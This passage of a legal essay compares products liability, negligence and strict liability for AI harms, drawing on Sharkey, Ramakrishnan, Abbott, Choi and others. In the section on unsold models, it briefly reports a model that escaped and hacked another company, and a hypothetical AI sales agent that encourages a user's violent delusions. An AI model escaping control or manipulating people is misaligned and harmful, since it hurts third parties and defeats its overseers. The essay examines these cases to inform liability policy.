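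A hypothetical device examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, and its maker retrains it after sale. In trials it caught 90 percent of cases, but very few of the patients were severely nearsighted. It now screens 100,000 people a year, of whom 20,000 have the disease. It still catches 90 percent (16,200) of the 18,000 who are not severely nearsighted, but only 60 percent (1,200) of the 2,000 who are. Its overall rate is 87 percent (17,400 of 20,000). A maker that tracks only the overall rate would see a small decline, while the device misses the disease in 800 severely nearsighted patients a year instead of the 200 doctors would have expected from the trials.

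One of these patients loses her sight and sues over the design and the lack of a warning. Her lawyer obtains the maker's records, and an expert breaks down the results by patient group. If the FDA never saw such a breakdown, her claim rests on new evidence of risk and should proceed under Sharkey's model. The FDA can then require a warning, and the maker can retrain the device, perhaps under its existing change control plan. A later patient who uses the same evidence to demand a stronger warning than the FDA chose should lose. But if the retraining made the device worse for another group, a patient from that group should be able to sue, because the FDA reviewed the retraining plan but not this result.

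The example also shows a problem with the model. If the device had premarket approval, *Riegel* would block most claims even though the evidence was new. Sharkey writes that premarket approval would preempt claims over high-risk AI devices, which is hard to reconcile with her rule that new risk evidence should let a claim proceed. The rule seems better here, since her drug analogy assumes that even rigorous trials miss some risks. But state courts cannot adopt it for these devices while *Riegel* stands.

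There is also the practical problem that each patient knows only about her own missed diagnosis and cannot tell from it that nearsighted people are at special risk. Somebody has to notice the pattern before a lawyer will pay for an expert. If the maker had to report its results by group every few months, the FDA could find the problem sooner, without waiting for anyone to go blind. Lawsuits are more useful as a backup when the maker has not collected the data or has not handed it over.

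### What insurers are meant to add

Sharkey treats liability insurance as another part of the loop. An insurer can advise its customers on how to avoid claims, which she calls "coaching", and can charge riskier customers more. An insurer that covered several makers of eye-screening software might notice the problem with nearsighted patients before any one maker did. It could then offer a lower premium to makers that break down their results by group, and over time reporting results this way might become an industry standard.

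Sharkey adds the condition that insurers coach customers when they know more than those customers about some way of reducing risk. Insurers could plausibly know more than small firms do. Of the 740 companies with an AI device on the FDA's list at the end of 2025, 502 had only one, according to AuntMinnie, so an insurer with many such customers could easily know things that each of them does not. This is less plausible for a company that trains foundation models, because its researchers know far more about the models than any insurer does.

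Sharkey's example of existing insurance is IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic retinopathy. In 2018 it became the first autonomous AI diagnostic device the FDA authorized. Its maker carries malpractice insurance and has agreed to cover the liability of doctors who use it. Sharkey finds it curious that the company bought malpractice insurance rather than products liability insurance. The developers explained that a company whose software makes a diagnosis on its own takes on a liability similar to a doctor's. The example shows that at least one developer expected to be sued, but it fits awkwardly with Sharkey's products liability framework, because malpractice is a form of negligence and the company was insuring its software as if it were a professional.

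Insurance for AI may also develop slowly. When strict products liability arrived in the 1960s, general business policies already covered accidental bodily injury, so insurers did not need a new product. Cyber insurance took longer. As Sharkey recounts from her work with Kenneth Abraham, most companies at first assumed they could not be liable for security breaches and saw no need for cover. After some courts held otherwise, insurers offered cyber cover as an optional addition to general policies and later as a separate policy. Cyber insurance premiums grew by 61 percent in 2021.

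That growth shows that insurers will build a market once enough customers want one, but not that they made their customers' computers any safer. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw a more cautious lesson from cybersecurity for AI policy in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, cites their article as broadly in line with his conclusion that liability cannot remain the main way of dealing with AI as dangerous capabilities emerge. Sharkey does not claim that insurance alone would be enough, and she leaves open whether a real market for AI liability cover will appear.

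### Does the fear of lawsuits hide the evidence?

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale who prefers negligence to products liability for AI, raises a more basic problem with the loop. A company that tests its product for dangers creates evidence that may help plaintiffs prove the product caused an injury. The results may also show that the company knew of the risk, which exposes it to punitive damages, awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. A self-interested company may therefore prefer not to test.

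Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its chatbot has a flaw that will cause $20 million of harm. A $1 million study would reveal any such flaw, and fixing it would cost another $5 million. Without the study, victims could prove only a tenth of their losses, so the developer would pay $2 million if the flaw exists, an expected cost of $1 million. With the study, the developer would have little choice but to fix any flaw it found, because victims could use the results against it. Its expected cost would then be $3.5 million ($1 million plus half of $5 million). The developer therefore expects to save $2.5 million by skipping the study, even though the study would prevent $10 million of expected harm.

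The same incentive can affect how a developer releases a model. Ramakrishnan compares a model that users reach through the developer's servers, which can log what they do, with one that anybody can download and run. If a criminal uses the downloaded model in a cyberattack, the victims may never be able to show which model was used. Because victims must prove causation, the developer benefits from choosing the riskier form of release.

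Makers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods face the same temptation, but federal agencies can demand tests, order recalls or require disclosure. Ramakrishnan argues that AI developers face no comparable oversight. California and New York now require developers of the most advanced models to adopt protocols against certain catastrophic harms, but neither state reviews models before release the way the FDA reviews devices. The problem also matters more for AI than for most products because much of the expertise needed to understand AI's risks is inside the companies that develop it.

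There is a good reply to this, and much of the evidence for it comes from Ramakrishnan's own article. A company that does not test has little to show a jury when it claims to have been careful. When the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, the company defended itself by saying it had tested the model thoroughly and pointing to the safety scorecard it publishes. Lawsuits can also bring out information that a company already has. The Raine complaint alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. That remains an allegation, but a court can order a company to produce documents about such a claim. In a 2016 study of car recalls, Conor Dwyer Reynolds found evidence that private litigators' investigations had directly helped start some of them.

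Another possible answer is to make defects and causation easier to prove, as the presumptions in the EU directive do. In the example above, the developer avoids the study because victims can prove so little without it. If they could prove half of their losses from other evidence, the expected cost of skipping the study would rise from $1 million to $5 million, and the developer would do better to run it. Easier proof would therefore help victims and also reduce what developers gain by avoiding such studies. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could also impose extra damages on developers that fail to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm they cause. He doubts that any such change would be enough.

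The recall study supports Sharkey's point that private suits can uncover dangers a regulator has not yet acted on. But it covers the car industry, where a federal safety agency can investigate a defect and order a recall of every affected car. A suit over a general-purpose chatbot may produce damages, bad publicity and a change in one company's product, all of which are useful. But no agency has the job of working out whether other chatbots share the fault, so the agency reference model cannot be applied. And if the parties settle early, as they did in *Garcia*, much of the evidence may never become public.

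Sharkey could reply that this is why she wants a regulator involved early. Ramakrishnan agrees with her on that, but they still disagree about how long lawsuits can be the main way to govern AI. In 2024 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature because dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged, and that tort law should govern AI instead. By 2026 he had concluded that those capabilities were emerging, and he called for laws requiring developers to investigate risks under independent supervision before anyone is hurt.

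## Scholars' objections and Sharkey's later position

Sharkey replies to two other law professors who had proposed different rules for AI before the essay appeared. Ryan Abbott would have courts judge an autonomous computer much as they judge a person, and Bryan Choi would have them look at the people who build it.

### Judging the computer or its builders

If a crane operator misreads a location and drops a steel frame on a passerby, the passerby has to show that the operator was careless. If a computer runs the crane and makes the same mistake, the passerby can sue the manufacturer under strict liability, which is easier to prove. In *The Reasonable Computer*, Abbott (2018) argues that this difference discourages businesses from replacing people with machines, even when the machines are safer.

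Abbott gives the example of two vehicles, one driven by a human and one self-driving, that each travel 10 billion miles. The human driver causes one death per 100 million miles, or 100 in all, and the self-driving car causes one per billion, or 10. Making the self-driving car ten times safer would cut the total from 110 deaths to 101. Replacing the human driver with a second copy of the existing self-driving car would cut it to 20. Abbott concludes that once machines are much safer than people, weakening the incentive to perfect them is worthwhile if it leads more people to use them.

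Under his rule, a manufacturer that proves its machine is safer on average than a person would face negligence instead of strict liability. The court would ignore how well the company had designed the computer and hold the manufacturer liable if the computer acted less carefully than a reasonable person would have. Plaintiffs could also use accident data to challenge the safety claim. If a car's maker predicted one death per 200 million miles and the car caused one per 50 million, strict liability would apply again.

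Sharkey replies that the main test for design defects is already close to negligence. This answers Abbott's complaint well, since a manufacturer with the best feasible design would usually win a design-defect case. She adds that products liability can require more than human-level safety, either because consumers come to expect it or because a reasonable design change would slightly reduce the risk across many cars.

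The two rules can still give opposite results. Suppose a self-driving car hits a cyclist whom any attentive driver would have seen, and no feasible design would have done better. The manufacturer would be liable under Abbott's rule but not under the risk-utility test. Now suppose a child runs into the road too fast for any human to stop, but a $50 sensor would have stopped the car. The manufacturer would not be liable under Abbott's rule but probably would be under the risk-utility test. Sharkey's approach seems better here because it gives companies a reason to keep improving machines that already outperform people. Abbott's would eventually do the same, by holding computers to the standard of other computers. But he would hold people to that standard as well, which would make human drivers liable for almost any accident they cause.

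Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, objects that scholars who compare AI to a person and those who compare it to a product both treat the system as a self-contained object and play down the human work behind it. He considers malpractice law as an alternative. In a malpractice case, jurors ask whether a doctor followed the profession's customary practices, and they may not decide that the custom itself is unreasonable. Choi thinks this deference suits work that depends more on judgment than on settled science, often turns out badly even when done competently, and is essential to society.

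Sharkey presents Choi as an advocate of malpractice law for AI developers, but Choi found the case for it less clear for them than for ordinary programmers, partly because experts might come to agree on how to do much of the work, and partly because society did not yet depend on it. For the time being he favored strict liability, which American law once imposed on aviation for similar reasons. Later, courts could use the malpractice standard where experts still disagree and ordinary negligence where they agree. Choi's article therefore supports a stricter rule than Sharkey's in the short term. In a piece for Lawfare, he has also argued that courts can allow negligence claims against AI developers without waiting for legislation.

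Sharkey answers Choi's objection by pointing out that products liability allows plenty of evidence about people's conduct. Manufacturing defects often come from human error, and a plaintiff can cite how a developer cleaned its training data or tested its model. This shows that jurors could hear the evidence but not that they would give it the right weight, which is the issue Ramakrishnan later addressed.

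### What products liability adds to negligence

If courts decide most design cases by a test close to negligence, it is fair to ask why products liability is worth using. Sharkey borrows an answer from Chinmayi Sharma and Benjamin Zipursky's work on software security. They argue that looking at faults in the product encourages improvement, whereas looking at the defendant's practices rewards companies for doing what everyone else does. This argument is strong against malpractice law, where custom sets the standard, but weaker against ordinary negligence, because jurors there can find a whole industry's custom unreasonable.

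The burden of proof is a more concrete advantage, at least in some states. In California, once a plaintiff shows that a product's design was a substantial factor in the injury, the defendant must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In an ordinary negligence case, the plaintiff has to prove carelessness. The difference could decide a case against an AI developer, because the developer holds most of the evidence. The advantage is much smaller where the plaintiff must prove a reasonable alternative design.

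Products liability also applies to distributors and retailers that did not make the product. The risk-utility test may help Sharkey's feedback loop by producing more information than a truly strict rule would, because plaintiffs usually have to hire an expert to study the design. Ramakrishnan accepts that plaintiffs who must prove fault will investigate more, but he doubts it is fair to make an injured person do extra work for the public's benefit.

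Jim Dempsey, another writer on software security, thinks this approach would leave developers unsure what the law requires while judges work out the standard slowly and inconsistently. Sharkey says Dempsey overlooks the information that lawsuits produce. That information is a benefit to weigh against the uncertainty, but it doesn't make the standard any clearer.

### Models that nobody has sold

Ramakrishnan calls Sharkey probably the most prominent defender of products liability for AI, and he responds to her at length. His simplest objection is that products liability covers only products that a company sells or otherwise distributes commercially, but a model can do a great deal of harm without being distributed commercially.

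An employee might steal a model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, and use the model to kill people. The developer may have guarded the weights carelessly, but it did not sell or distribute them. The same is true if a foreign adversary intercepts weights on their way to a government laboratory. OpenAI representatives have made such a delivery, carrying one model's weights into Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security. A developer might also lend an unreleased model to an outside tester without checking whether the tester's staff can be trusted.

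Companies use their own models too. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer uses an unreleased model as a sales agent on message boards. The model encourages a stranger's delusions about his brother, and the stranger attacks the brother. The developer has sold the chatbots that the agent was promoting, but not the agent itself, so the brother has no products liability claim. Ramakrishnan also reports that one internally deployed model has already escaped and hacked into another company.

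It is less clear whether products liability applies to open release, in which a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. A court might call the release commercial distribution if the developer hoped to gain a business advantage. If the developer had no commercial motive, Ramakrishnan thinks products liability almost certainly does not apply.

Negligence can cover all of these cases, because people generally owe a duty of care when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm. Florida's highest court applied that duty in 2008 to an organization that possessed anthrax, holding that it had to guard against theft and criminal misuse. Courts could instead define distribution more broadly, but Ramakrishnan warns that if publishing a model for free counted as distribution, a hobbyist who built a small app on it might be liable for its defects along with the developer.

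Ramakrishnan is right about the gap. It is serious because theft and internal use could involve the most dangerous models, which developers may decide not to sell. But Sharkey never proposed to abolish negligence, and Ramakrishnan says that AI can still be classified as a product, though negligence must remain available alongside products liability. The gap is harder to reconcile with Sharkey's broader claim that a products liability lens is the most promising approach to AI's new and uncertain risks.

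### What jurors would look at

Ramakrishnan worries that, even when a company has sold its model, products liability would draw jurors' attention to the finished product and away from how the company trained, tested and supervised it. In a California design defect case, the judge tells jurors to consider the severity and likelihood of the harm and the feasibility, cost and disadvantages of a safer design. In a negligence case, jurors instead decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted.

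Suppose a company skips tests that would have revealed its model's tendency to encourage self-harm. Ramakrishnan thinks questions about an "alternative design" would confuse jurors here, because the victim's complaint is about testing and because developers largely discover a model's weights through automated training instead of designing them. This example isn't fully convincing, because if a filter would have blocked the harmful answers, jurors can compare the model with a version that had the filter. The missing tests then explain why the company did not add one.

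The objection is stronger when no fix existed and the only safe choice was not to release the model. Courts rarely find a product defective if there was no safer alternative, unless the product has very little social value. In a negligence case, though, they can consider the decision to release the product. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

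Human supervision raises a similar problem. A developer may rely on software to flag suspicious use and on employees to review what the software flags. If a tired employee misses an obvious cyberattack, a different model would not have helped. How much human review is reasonable also depends on how well the software works, so judging the software's design alone makes little sense.

Ramakrishnan also thinks that products liability favors customers' interests over other people's. He cites a case in which people injured by a fertilizer bomb sued the fertilizer's manufacturer. A federal appeals court rejected their design claim because they could not show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect. A developer faces the same conflict if the only way to make a model less useful for starting a pandemic is to make it less useful to legitimate biologists. The risk-utility test can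 account for harm to outsiders, but Ramakrishnan worries that courts' concern with consumers will influence how they apply it.

He offers no experiments with real or mock jurors, so his account of what they would do is a prediction. But he has some evidence that adding a negligence claim may not solve the problem. In a California case about the Chevrolet Blazer, an appeals court held that jurors could not find General Motors negligent in designing the vehicle if they also found that the design was not defective.

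Ramakrishnan concedes Sharkey's point that plaintiffs can cite developers' choices about data and testing. He also accepts that many states let plaintiffs bring negligence and design claims together. He thinks classifying AI models as products may be right on balance, and that courts might be able to correct the distortions he describes. He is even open to strict products liability for flagrant malfunctions, such as a chatbot that endorses a user's obviously psychotic delusions.

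Ramakrishnan also admits that negligence has gaps of its own. Developers usually owe no duty to avoid causing purely financial or emotional harm, so a customer defrauded by an AI sales agent might have no negligence claim. He wants courts to extend the duty of care to such cases. He would also borrow a rule from products liability that lets jurors infer carelessness from a malfunction without further proof.

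### When a company cannot pay for the harm

Gabriel Weil, another law professor, thinks negligence is too lenient toward AI developers. As Ramakrishnan explains Weil's view, a court in a negligence case looks for a precaution the developer should have taken, but there may be none if scientists cannot yet predict or prevent some dangerous behavior. Weil would therefore make developers of advanced AI strictly liable. He also expects victims to have trouble proving that a skipped test caused their injuries, because nobody can trace what happened inside the model.

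Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. He found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defense that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. On causation, he points to a 1998 opinion by Judge Guido Calabresi, whose theory Sharkey uses. If conduct is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, Calabresi would let jurors infer that the negligence caused it. That inference could help the foragers who can show only a 40 percent chance that a safeguard would have saved them, though not every court goes as far as Calabresi did.

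Ramakrishnan's other argument against strict liability concerns disasters so large that they would bankrupt the developer. Suppose a company with $5 billion in assets has a model that, without precautions, has a 2 percent chance of causing $200 billion of damage. The company can choose among three safety regimes. Because it cannot lose more than it owns, it counts a disaster as a loss of $5 billion.

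| Safety regime | Remaining risk | Company's expected cost under strict liability | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced, $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive, $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under the basic regime, the company's expected cost is $60 million ($10 million plus 1 percent of $5 billion), while society's is $2.01 billion ($10 million plus 1 percent of $200 billion). A strictly liable company would choose the basic regime, even though the comprehensive one would be better for society.

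Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the company a better incentive because it may escape liability by taking more care. His numbers support this only up to a point. If courts treated the advanced regime as reasonable care, the company would spend $50 million on it and owe nothing, which is better than $60 million. But if courts required the comprehensive regime, the company would have to spend $200 million to avoid liability, and it would do better to choose the basic regime and risk bankruptcy. No liability rule could make it worthwhile for this company to spend $200 million, because even with no precautions its expected loss is only $100 million (2 percent of $5 billion). The example therefore supports safety regulation, which Ramakrishnan also wants, even more than it supports negligence.

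The arguments against strict liability apply to Weil's proposal and to the strict liability that Choi favored for the near term. They have little force against most of Sharkey's framework, because under the risk-utility test, as under negligence, a company can avoid liability by choosing a reasonably safe design.

The example does help to explain a fear that Ifeoma Ajunwa raised in a 2025 review for Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars recommend recent work. Ajunwa worried that developers would treat Sharkey's framework as permission to "break things and pay damages later". A company that had to pay for all the harm it caused would have good reason to take any precaution that cost less than the harm it prevented. But companies often pay for only part of the harm, because victims settle cheaply, sue a company that has run out of money or cannot prove their cases. Ramakrishnan cites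 Sharkey's own earlier article on punitive damages to support the point that compensation alone can leave companies with too little reason to take care.

Ajunwa still praised the essay as a sharp answer to people who say that nobody can regulate AI until its effects are known, and the framework as a creative and useful stopgap. But she doubted that products liability could compensate everyone AI harms, because courts award damages only for harm that a plaintiff can quantify. Her examples were damage to reputation and harm from the way AI represents people, which may be speculative or lie in the future. Her point about quantifying harm is somewhat overstated, since juries regularly put a figure on pain and suffering. For reputation, the larger obstacle is that products liability traditionally deals with physical injury, as Sharkey had acknowledged.

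### From one framework to several

Two years after the essay, Sharkey took a broader view in *Untangling AI Liability*, an article with Kenneth Abraham that the *California Law Review* is due to publish in 2027. In a draft dated February 2026, they argue that no single rule suits all AI. They think it will usually be unworkable to treat every form of AI as a product, to treat every form as a service subject to negligence, or to give all of it an immunity like the one in Section 230. They would use negligence, products liability, strict liability or rules made by legislatures, depending on the setting and the type of harm.

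Abraham and Sharkey keep much of Sharkey's earlier position. They still think that ordinary tort law can handle most AI cases with modest changes, and that the black box is less of an obstacle than many scholars suppose. They also still give regulation and insurance important roles.

Sharkey nevertheless no longer singles out products liability. In 2024, she called it the most promising lens for regulating AI, and that September she still wrote in Lawfare that few approaches held as much promise. In 2026, she presents it as one of several options, along with negligence, which she had argued against in her replies to Abbott and Choi.

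This substantially revises how widely her framework applies but does not reject it. Sharkey had already accepted that some harms fell outside products liability and that some customized AI looked more like a service. Under the new position, a court could still treat a mass-market chatbot as a product when it physically injures someone. Abraham also seems to have changed his position. In 2019, he and Robert Rabin questioned whether the idea of a defect was worth keeping for fully automated vehicles, as Choi notes, and proposed a no-fault system instead. The new article includes self-driving cars among the cases that conventional tort principles can handle.

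The new approach fits the variety of harms better than the old one, but it makes the law harder to predict. The same model might misidentify a mushroom, falsely accuse someone of a crime and give a business bad advice. Different rules for these harms could make sense, just as a newspaper can be sued for defamation over an article and for negligence over its delivery van. But a chatbot's harms are harder to separate than a newspaper's, because it causes all of them by producing text.

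Ramakrishnan draws the opposite conclusion from the versatility of foundation models and wants to base the law on one general duty of reasonable care. Abraham and Sharkey acknowledge that the common law has moved toward more uniform rules for centuries, and that it is an open question whether courts can now apply several different rules to what looks like a single technology.
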